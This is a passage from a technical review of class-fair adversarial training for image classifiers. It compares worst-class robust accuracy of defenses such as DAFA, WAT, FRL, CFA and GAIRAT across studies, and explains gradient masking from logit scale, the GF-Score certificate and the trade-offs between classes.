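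| WAT | Zhang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 30.7% | 20.7% | +10.0 |
| DAFA | Lee and colleagues | A3 | 30.53% | 21.31% | +9.2 |
| DAFA | Medi and colleagues | A3 | 30.20% | 23.11% | +7.1 |
| DAFA | Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 29.0% | 25.9% | +3.1 |
| CFA | Wei and colleagues | AutoAttack | 26.5% | 21.7% | +4.8 |
| CFA | Lee and colleagues | A3 | 27.62% | 21.31% | +6.3 |
| FRL | Wei and colleagues | AutoAttack | 25.4% | 21.7% | +3.7 |
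| FRL | Li and Liu | AutoAttack | 26.1% | 21.7% | +4.4 |
| FRL | Lee and colleagues | A3 | 25.84% | 21.31% | +4.5 |
| FRL | Zhang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 28.3% | 20.7% | +7.6 |
| FRL | Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 28.1% | 25.9% | +2.2 |
| BAT | Lee and colleagues | A3 | 17.82% | 21.31% | −3.5 |
| BAT | Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 20.7% | 25.9% | −5.2 |

The defended models' worst-class accuracy reproduces more consistently than their gains over the baseline. DAFA's worst-class accuracy stays within 1.6 points across three teams, but its gain over TRADES ranges from 3.1 to 9.2 points because the worst-class accuracy of TRADES ranges from 20.7% to 25.9%. A nine-point gain for DAFA therefore depends on how well TRADES was trained, and a team can inflate its own method's gain by putting less effort into the baseline.

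FRL's gain is positive in all five studies that used a strong attack. The exception is Sun and colleagues' original BAT comparison, where FRL did worse than TRADES even under PGD-20. Their FRL models had a clean accuracy of about 85%, compared with roughly 83% in the tests by Wei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, so they may have been less robust.

The checkpoint rules also differ. Wei and colleagues picked the epoch with the best combined score, Zhang and colleagues reported the best results, and Lee and colleagues mostly averaged five late epochs. This choice can decide a ranking, since FRL takes the lead over CFA at the last checkpoint. Lee and colleagues' protocol has the strongest safeguards because it includes several seeds, a separate baseline for each schedule and a test of DAFA under the competing methods' settings. But they chose λ for DAFA on each dataset, and a common schedule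 that suits DAFA may not suit the others. CFA's average clean accuracy, for example, dropped from 79.81% on its own schedule to 76.79% on DAFA's.

The fairest comparisons are between two defenses that the testers did not design, because a team has less reason to favor one rival over another than to favor itself. On the worst class, WAT beat FRL by 2.7 points in tests by Lee and colleagues and by 2.4 points in tests by Zhang and colleagues. FRL beat BAT by 8.0 points in tests by Lee and colleagues and by 7.4 points in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The order of CFA and FRL is unsettled, since CFA led by 1.8 points in the DAFA study and trailed by 1.8 in the FAAL study. Zhao and colleagues, who designed neither DAFA nor FRL, found DAFA only 0.9 points ahead of FRL, a difference of nine images.

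## Attacks built against the defense, and measures that need no attack

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a defense may have a weakness that none of them exploits. To find such weaknesses, researchers build adaptive attacks, each designed against one defense. They often find gradient masking, which reweighting the training loss can apparently cause. The clearest case is GAIRAT, which weights individual images instead of classes. It had a large lead under PGD but fell behind under better attacks.

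### How the scale of the logits misleads PGD

PGD usually follows the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Multiplying every logit by ten changes these probabilities but not the network's decision, because the highest logit stays highest. A defense can therefore change what PGD does by rescaling its logits, without making any image harder to attack.

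Suppose a hypothetical three-class network gives a picture of a cat logits of 0.3 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0 for truck, so the attacker should aim for dog. Brightening a certain pixel raises the dog logit at a rate of 1, lowers the truck logit at a rate of 1.5 and leaves the cat logit unchanged, so the attacker should brighten it. But the cross-entropy gradient weights each logit's change by the probability of its class. The probabilities are 37.8%, 34.2% and 28.0%, so the gradient for that pixel is 0.342 × 1 − 0.280 × 1.5 = −0.078. Because this is negative, PGD darkens the pixel, which lowers the dog logit.

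The table shows what happens to the same picture when all three logits grow by the same factor.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy gradient for the pixel | PGD's move | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 37.8%, 34.2%, 28.0% | −0.078 | darkens (wrong) | −0.33 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | +0.207 | brightens (right) | −0.33 |
| 3000, 2000, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | none | −0.33 |

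Small logits make PGD spread its attack over all the wrong classes, and very large logits leave it without a usable gradient. The masked model in Croce and Hein's tests had very large logits, and its gradient was zero for almost every pixel.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio), which AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy, does not depend on the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

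Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.3 − 0), or −0.33, at every scale. The gradient for the pixel is positive in all three rows, so an attack using this loss always brightens it. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and above 0 when it misclassifies it.

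The denominator needs the third-highest logit because, for a correctly classified image, the gap between the highest and the second-highest is the same size as the numerator. Dividing by that gap would make the loss −1 everywhere and leave no gradient. The targeted version, which aims at one class t, has the same problem when t is the third-highest class. It therefore subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

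$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The CW loss also targets a single competing class, so small logits do not misdirect the attack. Its value still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could mask its gradient too. They ran Auto-PGD with each loss on 43 models. On average, the models classified 54.00% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. CW was up to 21 percentage points weaker than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points stronger.

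### GAIRAT and its re-evaluation

GAIRAT comes from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). Its designers argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked training image, so training should concentrate on the images closest to the decision boundary. They estimated closeness by running PGD for K steps and counting the steps κ at which the network still classified the image correctly. The weight of the image is then

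$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With K at 10 and λ at 0, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.5 for an image that withstands five steps, 0.018 for one that withstands seven, and 0.000045 for one that withstands all ten, which is about 1/22,000 of the first weight. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch, which leaves these ratios unchanged. All images are weighted equally at the start of training, for 60 epochs in the main experiment.

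GAIRAT looked strong under PGD. On a WideResNet-32-10, it scored 57.81% under PGD-20, against 51.96% for standard adversarial training, and lost only 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Increasing the PGD steps from 10 to 100 made little difference once the attack had converged. But combining GAIRAT with TRADES gave an early warning that the gain could shrink under a stronger attack. The combination beat plain TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20, but by only 2.4 under a version with 40 steps and five random starts. In an appendix, GAIRAT's designers also reported that a CW attack cut the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard training to around 40% on ResNet-18.

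Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, built an attack against this defense. It is ordinary PGD, except that it multiplies the logits by a constant α before computing the probabilities. The attacker chooses α by trying values from 0.01 to 100. The attack uses α only to craft the image, which the network then classifies as usual.

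GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest when the attack multiplied the logits by α = 10. Hitaj and colleagues summarize the drop as 55% to 44%. Their detailed results list 53.76% under PGD-20, a figure from the GAIRAT paper, and 43.89% under the scaled attack, which they measured on a network they had retrained. The second figure is below the 46.73% that standard adversarial training reached under unscaled PGD-20, although GAIRAT was meant to improve on that method. The same scaling made the attack weaker against the standard model, which then scored 52.61%, so an evaluator has to search for the best α for each model.

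Hitaj and colleagues attribute their result to restoring vanished gradients and cite Croce and Hein's experiment in support. But in that experiment the logits were too large, and dividing them fixed the problem. GAIRAT's logits had to be multiplied instead, which suggests that they were small and that the attack was pushing in the wrong direction, as in the first row of the table above. This is an inference from the effect of α, since Hitaj and colleagues did not measure the logits.

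The weighting rule is a plausible cause. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit pulls away from the others, so in ordinary training easy images tend to enlarge the logits. GAIRAT gives easy images almost no weight in the loss. The remaining images lie near the boundary, where a confident mistake produces a large loss, so training favors small logits.

Hitaj and colleagues had not run AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) did in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, after training GAIRAT themselves on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

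| Dataset and network | Standard, PGD-20 | GAIRAT, PGD-20 | Standard, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack | GAIRAT's lead, PGD-20 | GAIRAT's lead, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 57.50% | 67.27% | 53.98% | 46.41% | +9.8 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 53.48% | 64.89% | 49.30% | 41.35% | +11.4 | −8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 32.27% | 30.55% | 28.66% | 24.19% | −1.7 | −4.5 |
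| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 59.05% | 70.29% | 47.66% | 38.26% | +11.2 | −9.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 87.43% | 87.25% | 87.19% | 85.00% | −0.2 | −2.2 |

GAIRAT does worse than standard adversarial training on every dataset under AutoAttack, although it had led by about ten points or more in three of the five comparisons. Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10, which may have favored the epochs in which GAIRAT's gradients were most misleading for PGD.

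They also ran AutoAttack's components separately on the larger CIFAR-10 network. GAIRAT scored 67.27% under PGD, 63.14% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 46.48% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The two Auto-PGD attacks share a step-size rule, so the change of loss accounts for the difference of nearly 17 points. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 55.19%. An attack that uses gradients has more information and should do better, so Square Attack's 12-point advantage over cross-entropy PGD shows that the gradients are misleading.

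### What later work on weighting images changed

MART, an older method that also weights images differently, shows a milder form of the problem. Its loss resembles that of TRADES but multiplies the KL term by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MART scored 56.30% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 51.87% with the DLR loss and 51.28% under FAB. They call this gradient masking too. The evidence is weaker than for GAIRAT, because the gap between the cross-entropy and DLR scores is only about four points, and MART scored 58.59% under Square Attack, higher than under the gradient attacks.

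Yang and colleagues' own method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), also gives fragile images more weight, but in a different part of the loss. It starts from a bound on the robust error. When an attack succeeds, some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half. The bound therefore counts only the images whose correct class falls below one half under attack. Replacing the yes-or-no conditions with smooth quantities gives the training loss

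$$\sum_i\Big\{\mathrm{LS}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\,\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

where x′ is the attacked image and LS is cross-entropy with slightly smoothed labels. The first term has the same weight for every image. Only the KL term varies with how badly the attack hurts. This may be why ARoW avoids GAIRAT's trouble, since easy images still contribute their full classification loss. GAIRAT's designers had found that putting their weights on MART's KL term had little effect, so their PGD gains seem to have come from weighting the classification loss.

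On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, ARoW scored 55.17% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, 56.07% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 63.50% under Square Attack. None of these figures suggests gradient masking. ARoW's lead over TRADES was still smaller under AutoAttack (0.8 points) than under the weaker PGD-20 (1.6 points). Part of the lead comes from label smoothing, since TRADES with smoothed labels scored 54.66% under AutoAttack, half a point below ARoW.

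A variant called CoW reverses MART's rule by multiplying the KL term by the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The rationale is that an image the network already gets wrong without an attack adds nothing to the boundary error, so extra regularization on it doesn't help. CoW scored 54.79% under the DLR attack, nearly three percentage points above MART.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the test images by how robust a standard adversarially trained network was on them. In the least robust group, 357 images withstood PGD-10 with ARoW and 317 with TRADES. They used AutoAttack to compare ARoW with MART because of the suspected masking. Under that attack, 148 images in the least robust group withstood it with ARoW and 150 with MART. ARoW's largest gain over MART was in the next group up, where the counts were 865 and 729.

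They describe ARoW's better fairness as an unplanned benefit. Its worst-class accuracy under PGD-10 was 31.05%, compared with 27.10% for TRADES. Under PGD-20, accuracy on cats rose from 26.1% to 30.2%. They report no class accuracies under AutoAttack, so the gain for cats has been tested only under a weak attack, and the same team showed how misleading such tests can be.

### Whether weighting classes causes the same problem

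Class reweighting gives more or less weight to whole classes instead of single images. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), both WAT and CFOL (class focused online learning) have this effect. CFOL, from *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023), leaves the loss unchanged and learns during training how often to draw images from each class. Drawing cats twice as often has the same effect on average as doubling their weight, so the same question about masking applies to both approaches.

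Class weights differ from GAIRAT's weights in two ways that make masking less likely. First, their range is usually much narrower. In the configuration that Zhao and colleagues tried, a class weight could rise to 2.5, whereas GAIRAT's weights differ by a factor of thousands. WAT's class weights can differ by a factor of more than 100 if one class lags far behind throughout training. Second, every image in a class has the same weight, so easy cat images count as much as difficult ones and still push the network toward larger logits.

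If low weights shrink logits, the effect should appear in the strong classes, whose weights go down. PGD would then overstate accuracy on cars and trucks, which would inflate the average but not the worst-class accuracy. Remargining could instead inflate worst-class accuracy, because a larger training budget makes the weak class's images harder to fit, and the network may make flatter predictions for that class as a result. Li and Liu's results loosely fit this idea, because FRL's worst class lost more accuracy under AutoAttack when FRL combined reweighting with remargining. The difference was half a point on the smaller network and 1.4 points on the larger, too little to establish a mechanism.

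Average drops in accuracy can reveal masking as severe as GAIRAT's. In Yang and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell 21 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack for GAIRAT and 3.5 points for standard training. In Li and Liu's experiments, WAT and TRADES had nearly equal average drops, within 0.04 points of each other on ResNet-18. A single class with 20 points of false robustness would have added two points to WAT's average drop. Masking that severe is therefore unlikely even in one class, unless smaller drops in other classes offset it.

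Smaller effects could be missed, because three points of false robustness in the weakest class would add only 0.3 points to the average drop. WAT's worst-class drop was about three points larger than that of TRADES, and we cannot tell from the published accuracies whether mild masking contributed.

BAT and ABSLD deserve more suspicion than the other defenses because they act on the predictions directly. BAT's flattened predictions resemble the first row of the three-logit table. A network trained with ABSLD doesn't need large gaps between its logits to match the smooth labels of its easy classes, which could explain why ABSLD's average fell further than RSLAD's. An evaluator could test this explanation with little compute by rerunning PGD on each class with the logits multiplied by several constants and checking whether accuracy drops for the easy classes.

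### What an attack on a class-fair defense would vary

No adaptive attack on a class-fair defense seems to have been published, though one may exist under a title that does not mention fairness. Judging by GAIRAT's history, a tester would need to vary the attack's target class, loss, number of restarts and perturbation budget, and to run every variation on the baseline too, because attacking one model harder than the other would distort the measured gain.

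Because networks mistake cats mainly for dogs and other animals, a test of the cat class should mostly target those classes, from many starting points. AutoAttack's nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100, so worst-class results on CIFAR-100 could more easily miss errors.

A tester would run the attack with cross-entropy loss at several logit scales, then with the CW and DLR losses, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. The best scale could differ between classes if a defense treats the classes differently. Searching for a single scale α over the whole test set, as Hitaj and colleagues did, might miss the value that works on the weakest class.

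Extra restarts take little compute if the tester runs them only on images in the weakest classes that the model still classifies correctly. AutoAttack runs its cross-entropy attack once per image, for 100 steps. If the weakest class has 30% robust accuracy, only 300 of its 1,000 test images are left to attack, and ten more runs on each take less than a third of the compute of one run over the full test set. But a fair defense often has several classes within a few points of each other, and the tester should give all of them the extra restarts. Otherwise the class that got them would come out weakest only because it was attacked more heavily.

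Class-fair defenses often train each class with its own perturbation budget, so a result at 8/255 alone may depend on how those training budgets compare with 8/255. Plotting each class's accuracy from 2/255 to 16/255 would show whether the gain holds below and above this standard value. A defense's lead can change with the budget even without class-specific training. In a ResNet-18 experiment by Yang and colleagues, ARoW's lead over TRADES under AutoAttack shrank from 1.9 points at 4/255 to 1.2 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 12/255. The curve can also help detect masking. At a very large budget an attacker can turn any image into almost anything, so accuracy should approach zero, and if a class stays well above zero, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

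### How GF-Score works without an attack

Where an attack gives an upper bound on robustness, a certificate gives a lower bound that no attack can break, if its assumptions hold. With GF-Score, Shah and colleagues aim to give one for each class, by splitting up the GREAT Score of the whole model. For an image x with correct class y, the local score is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma(f(x))_y-\max_{j\neq y}\sigma(f(x))_j,\;0\Big\}$$

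The function σ (a sigmoid or softmax) maps the logits, divided by a temperature T, to values between 0 and 1. The score g(x) is the network's confidence margin multiplied by about 1.25, or zero if the network misclassifies the image. Shah and colleagues treat g(x) as a lower bound on how far an attacker must move the image to change the prediction. They average it over the images of class k to get $\Omega_k$, the class score used in their disparity indices. The computation requires one forward pass per image and no gradients.

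This certificate uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, while the class-fair defenses face attacks that limit the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and on a scale from 0 to 1, changing each by the usual budget of 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The highest possible GF-Score is 1.25, which guarantees safety only up to about 5.8/255 per pixel, so it can never certify a CIFAR-10 model at the usual budget. The best cat score among the 17 models, 0.335, corresponds to about 1.5/255.

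The score also describes only the average over a set of images, so a class score of 0.3 is compatible with many images having no protection at all. Shah and colleagues computed it with samples from a generative network, following the GREAT Score, and say that the bound is meaningful only if those samples resemble real data. The scores also contain random error. For 1,000 images per class, their bound puts every class score within 0.069 of its true value with 95% confidence. Two classes must then differ by about 0.14 before the bound establishes their order, and the gap between the weakest class and the next is smaller than that in all 17 models. The bound is conservative, though, and finding cats weakest in 13 of the 17 models is better evidence than any single score.

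The scale of the logits, which also affects PGD, is the more serious difficulty. With softmax, the cat picture from the three-logit example scores 0.045 when its logits are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Multiplying the network's logits by ten raises the score to 0.56 without moving the decision boundary. As the temperature approaches zero, the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.25, even if much smaller changes would fool the network. The formula therefore guarantees nothing about a single image without a further assumption about how quickly the network's outputs change around that image. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated, but in this case it would be too high.

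They choose the temperature by ranking the 17 models by score at each candidate value and keeping the value whose ranking agrees best with the ranking by clean accuracy. At the chosen value of 2.70, the rank correlation with RobustBench rose from 0.662 to 0.871, compared with 0.897 for the original method, which calibrates with a CW attack. On ImageNet the correlation rose from 0.900 to 1.000, but with only five models to rank. The temperature also changes the scores considerably. Augustin_WRN_ext fell from 0.526 to 0.330 and Wu2020 rose from 0.105 to 0.173, which reduced the ratio between them from about five to about two.

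These correlations are about how models rank. Shah and colleagues do not test whether the ranking of classes within a model matches class accuracies under AutoAttack, the agreement that matters most for worst-class claims.

The uncalibrated class scores, averaged over the 17 GF-Score models, can be roughly compared with the PGD-20 results of Yang and colleagues for a TRADES network. From weakest to strongest, the GF-Score order is cat, dog, deer, bird, airplane, frog, ship, horse, truck and automobile, and the TRADES order is cat, deer, bird, dog, ship, airplane, frog, horse, truck and automobile. The four weakest classes are the same in both, as are the three strongest, and the rank correlation calculated from the two tables is 0.93. But the models differ, PGD-20 is a weak attack, and the GF-Score models were trained against ℓ2 changes. The agreement may mostly reflect that cats are hard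 and cars are easy for almost any network to classify.

GF-Score could underestimate robustness on dogs. It ranks them the second weakest class on average, but under PGD-20 the TRADES network classified 48.6% of dogs correctly, compared with 35.6% of deer and 38.5% of birds. Low confidence on dogs, which resemble cats, may lower their score more than it lowers their accuracy under attack.

None of the 17 CIFAR-10 models is a class-fair defense, and including one could disrupt the ranking. ABSLD's class-specific labels should raise the network's confidence on cats and lower it on cars. GF-Score would count that as a gain for the weakest class even if no cat had become harder to attack.

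## Whether the weakest class gains at the expense of the others

A defense can make the weakest class more robust without weakening the others. It can also improve one class by weakening another. If training moves the boundary between cats and dogs so that the network answers "cat" more readily, cats become harder to attack and dogs near the boundary become easier. A defense can also give up accuracy on clean images for accuracy under attack. One defense can do all three, and worst-class accuracy alone does not show which of these occurred.

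### What the other nine classes lose

Each CIFAR-10 class has the same number of test images, so the average and worst-class accuracies are enough to work out how the other nine classes fared together. As before, W and A are the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and W′ and A′ are those of the defended model. If the same class is weakest in both models, the other nine classes together lose 10(A − A′) + (W′ − W) points. Dividing by the gain gives the loss per point gained:

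$$1+\frac{10\,(A-A')}{W'-W}$$

A value of 1 means the other classes together lose exactly as much as the weakest class gains. Below 1, the model as a whole has become more robust, and above 1 it has become less robust.

The table applies this to Lee and colleagues' A3 results, counting images out of 10,000 and comparing each defense with their main TRADES baseline. The "common schedule" column uses their second comparison, in which every method followed DAFA's training schedule. The table omits BAT because its weakest class lost accuracy.

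| Method | Robust images, weakest class | Robust images, other nine classes | Loss per point gained | Loss per point, common schedule | Clean images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFA | +92 | −167 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −41 |
| WAT | +72 | −422 | 5.8 | 4.8 | −107 |
| FRL | +45 | −557 | 12.3 | 5.2 | +93 |
| CFA | +63 | +35 | no loss | 3.6 | −223 |

With DAFA, WAT and FRL, the other classes lose more robust accuracy than the weakest class gains. FRL also has higher clean accuracy than TRADES but much lower robust accuracy, so it partly exchanges robust accuracy for clean accuracy. CFA instead improves robust accuracy on the other nine classes, but this depends on the training schedule. On DAFA's schedule, CFA's average robust accuracy is 1.5 points below that of TRADES.

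If a different class is weakest after training, the original weakest class gained more than the table shows, so any defense that lowered the average lost less per point gained. The loss-per-point figures for DAFA, WAT and FRL are therefore upper limits.

A crude baseline is to replace the TRADES network's answer with "cat" on a random share of images. If cats are the weakest class, their accuracy rises on average, and the other classes together lose about 6.1 points for each point cats gain. DAFA loses far fewer points per point gained than this baseline, and WAT only slightly fewer. FRL loses more in the main comparison and slightly fewer on the common schedule. However, the baseline would soon make another class the weakest, whereas WAT was more accurate than TRADES on both of the weakest classes, cats and deer, under all three attacks in Li and Liu's tests.

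### Pushing one setting further

Training the same network repeatedly while changing a single setting can show how the loss grows. Li and Liu did this with TRADES, raising the weight of the cat class from 0.05 to 0.25 while the other nine classes shared the remaining weight equally. The weakest class did better as the cat weight rose to 0.15, and worse beyond that. Equal weighting would give each class 0.10, so cats started at half their equal share, and part of the early gain came only from correcting that. At 0.25, cats had three times the weight of any other class. Extra weight should not make cats easier to attack, so the later drop most likely happened because another class became the weakest.

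Two other sweeps give exact figures. One varies η, which controls how strongly WAT's class weights react to losses, and the other varies λ, which controls how much weight DAFA moves between classes. The last column compares each row with the row above it.

| Setting | Average, robust | Worst class, robust | Average, clean | Worst class, clean | Loss per extra point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
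| **WAT, AutoAttack** | | | | | |
| TRADES | 48.64% | 21.7% | 82.11% | 64.6% | – |
| η = 0.01 | 47.65% | 22.6% | 81.54% | 68.0% | 12.0 |
| η = 0.05 | 47.05% | 28.1% | 81.76% | 69.3% | 2.1 |
| η = 0.1 | 46.04% | 30.1% | 80.98% | 69.5% | 6.1 |
| η = 0.5 | 43.98% | 31.1% | 79.30% | 67.3% | 21.6 |
| **DAFA, A3** | | | | | |
| TRADES | 49.80% | 21.31% | 82.04% | 65.70% | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 49.52% | 26.07% | 82.13% | 69.07% | 1.6 |
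| λ = 1.0 | 49.05% | 30.53% | 81.63% | 67.90% | 2.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 48.36% | 32.00% | 80.87% | 64.51% | 5.7 |
| λ = 2.0 | 47.39% | 29.27% | 79.80% | 62.16% | both fell |

Except in WAT's first step, which gained only nine correctly classified images, each additional point of worst-class accuracy lowers accuracy on the other classes more than the previous one did. The point that WAT gains in its last step, from η = 0.1 to 0.5, depends on the attack. Under CW, the same change lowered worst-class accuracy from 33.3% to 32.5%.

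DAFA's worst-class accuracy peaks at λ = 1.5 and then drops by almost three points. The similar classes that DAFA draws on, such as dogs, don't have high accuracy to begin with, and at λ = 2 one of them may have become the weakest class.

Clean accuracy on the weakest class peaks earlier, at λ = 0.5, and is below the TRADES level at λ = 1.5. The last 1.5 points of robust accuracy therefore come with a 3.4-point drop in clean worst-class accuracy. At λ = 0.5, DAFA raises the weakest class's accuracy under attack by 4.8 points, lowers average robust accuracy by 0.3 points and does not reduce clean accuracy.

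### Loss weight and training budget

Lee and colleagues tested DAFA's changes to the loss weights and the training budgets separately, using two network sizes and two kinds of adversarial training. The table gives worst-class accuracy under A3.

| Change | TRADES, ResNet-18 | TRADES, WideResNet-28 | Standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.31% | 26.24% | 18.27% |
| Loss weight only | 28.10% | 30.31% | 25.45% |
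| Training budget only | 23.64% | 28.81% | 15.24% |
| Both | 30.53% | 34.24% | 21.83% |

With TRADES on ResNet-18, the loss weight adds 6.8 points to the weakest class and the budget adds 2.3. Together they add 9.2, almost exactly the sum. The other classes lose about 1.6 points for each point the weakest class gains from the loss weight, compared with 2.2 for the budget.

With standard adversarial training, the larger budget lowers the weakest class's robust accuracy by three points and its clean accuracy from 64.55% to 54.91%. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because standard adversarial training uses only attacked images, while TRADES also trains on clean ones. When the attacked images of a class lie far from its clean images, the network may assign the area around the clean images to a third class. To test this, they trained on random points between each clean image and its attacked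 version, and the larger budget then raised worst-class accuracy by about two points.

The loss weight works well in both settings. In standard adversarial training, it raised the weakest class's robust accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered the average by only 0.12. The other classes together lost about 1.2 points for each point the weakest class gained, which is close to a one-for-one transfer. Worst-class accuracy on clean images also rose by 4.6 points.

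DAFA's loss weight applies only to clean images, but most of the gain appears under attack. With TRADES and both changes, worst-class accuracy rises by 2.2 points on clean images and by 9.2 points under attack. If the same class is weakest in both tests, the share of its correctly classified images that also withstand the attack rises from 32% to 45%. DAFA therefore does little to help the network recognize more cats and mostly moves the decision boundary away from those it already recognizes, as it would if the weakest class gained at the expense of the others.

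### Why DAFA takes robustness from similar classes

Earlier defenses hold back the easy classes most, which on CIFAR-10 are mainly vehicles. Lee and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because few attacked cat images are misclassified as trucks. They illustrate this with three classes on a line, each a bell curve of the same width. The hardest class, A, lies between a near neighbor, B, and a distant one, C.

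Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Put A at 0, B at 2 and C at −4, with a standard deviation of 1 and boundaries halfway between the centers. A's accuracy is about 82%, B's is 84% and C's is 98%. Suppose training has to raise A's accuracy by two points:

- Moving the boundary with B from 1 to 1.09 is enough, and B loses about 2.2 points.
- Moving the boundary with C instead means shifting it from −2 to −2.77, and C loses about 8.7 points.

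C can tolerate a loss better, but improving A at C's expense requires a loss four times as large. Few examples of A lie near the boundary between the two classes, so the boundary has to move far to capture them, and it then cuts into the dense part of C.

Lee and colleagues proved a related result for two classes. As the classes move apart, the classifier makes fewer errors on the harder one and the gap in error between them shrinks, with or without an attack. Their experiments agreed with the proof. Networks that distinguished birds from one other class did worst on birds when the other class was deer, better when it was horses and best when it was trucks. In a TRADES network trained on all ten classes, a class's robust accuracy was related to its average distance from the other classes but not to how varied its images were. Earlier theory had attributed the gap between classes to that variety.

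The evidence that similarity explains why the other classes lose little accuracy under DAFA is indirect. When Lee and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the network's internal features instead, they got almost the same result (29.60% on the worst class and 48.92% on average). But none of their ablations keeps the size of the weights and ignores similarity, which would show how much similarity contributes. The comparison with FRL doesn't show this either, because FRL also sets its weights and budgets differently.

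### How much of CFA's gain comes from weight averaging

CFA is the only defense in the first table that raises both average and worst-class accuracy without taking anything from the other classes. Its weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the current network and α is 0.85, so each epoch's influence halves about every four updates. Unlike CFA's selective version, ordinary averaging includes every epoch and uses no class information.

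Wei and colleagues, who designed CFA, tested its parts under AutoAttack, and Lee and colleagues tested them under A3.

| Added to TRADES | Wei: average | Wei: worst class | Lee: average | Lee: worst class | Lee: average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 21.7% | 48.91% | 20.42% | 84.08% |
| Ordinary averaging | 49.7% | 24.2% | 50.62% | 22.16% | 83.97% |
| Selective averaging | 49.4% | 25.1% | – | – | – |
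| Class-specific settings | 49.2% | 23.8% | 49.82% | 22.58% | 81.72% |
| Class-specific settings and ordinary averaging | – | – | 51.01% | 23.16% | 81.68% |
| CFA (class-specific settings and selective averaging) | 50.1% | 26.5% | 50.78% | 27.62% | 79.81% |
| DAFA and ordinary averaging | – | – | 50.63% | 29.95% | 83.19% |

Ordinary averaging alone accounts for 1.4 of CFA's 1.8 points of average gain in Wei and colleagues' tests, and for 1.7 of 1.9 points in Lee and colleagues'. Because it would make any defense more robust overall, the fairer baseline for CFA is TRADES with ordinary averaging.

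Compared with that baseline, CFA still improves the weakest class, by 2.3 points in the first set of tests and 5.5 in the second. The other nine classes together gain 1.7 points in the first set, but in the second they lose 0.7 points for each point that the weakest class gains. Both results suggest a small overall gain in robustness, but at the expense of clean accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, CFA correctly classified 416 fewer clean images than averaged TRADES and only 16 more attacked ones.

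DAFA with ordinary averaging has 7.8 points higher robust accuracy on its weakest class than averaged TRADES, but the two methods' average robust accuracy differs by at most 0.01 points. The other nine classes together therefore lose almost exactly what the weakest class gains. Clean accuracy drops by 0.8 points.

### The trade-off between average robustness and fairness

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found a tradeoff between average robust accuracy and fairness between classes. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the tradeoff worsens as the perturbation budget in training increases. Training with a larger budget would then raise average robust accuracy but leave the weakest class further behind.

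A toy problem from Wei and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each example has a sturdy feature, which the attacker cannot change, and weak features, which the attacker can reverse. The sturdy feature indicates the correct label for 85% of examples in the easy class and 70% in the hard class. A stronger training attack makes the classifier rely more on the sturdy feature, which the weight w measures. With a single weak feature, the robust accuracy of class y is

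$$R_y(w)=p_y\,\Phi(w-\eta)+(1-p_y)\,\Phi(-w-\eta)$$

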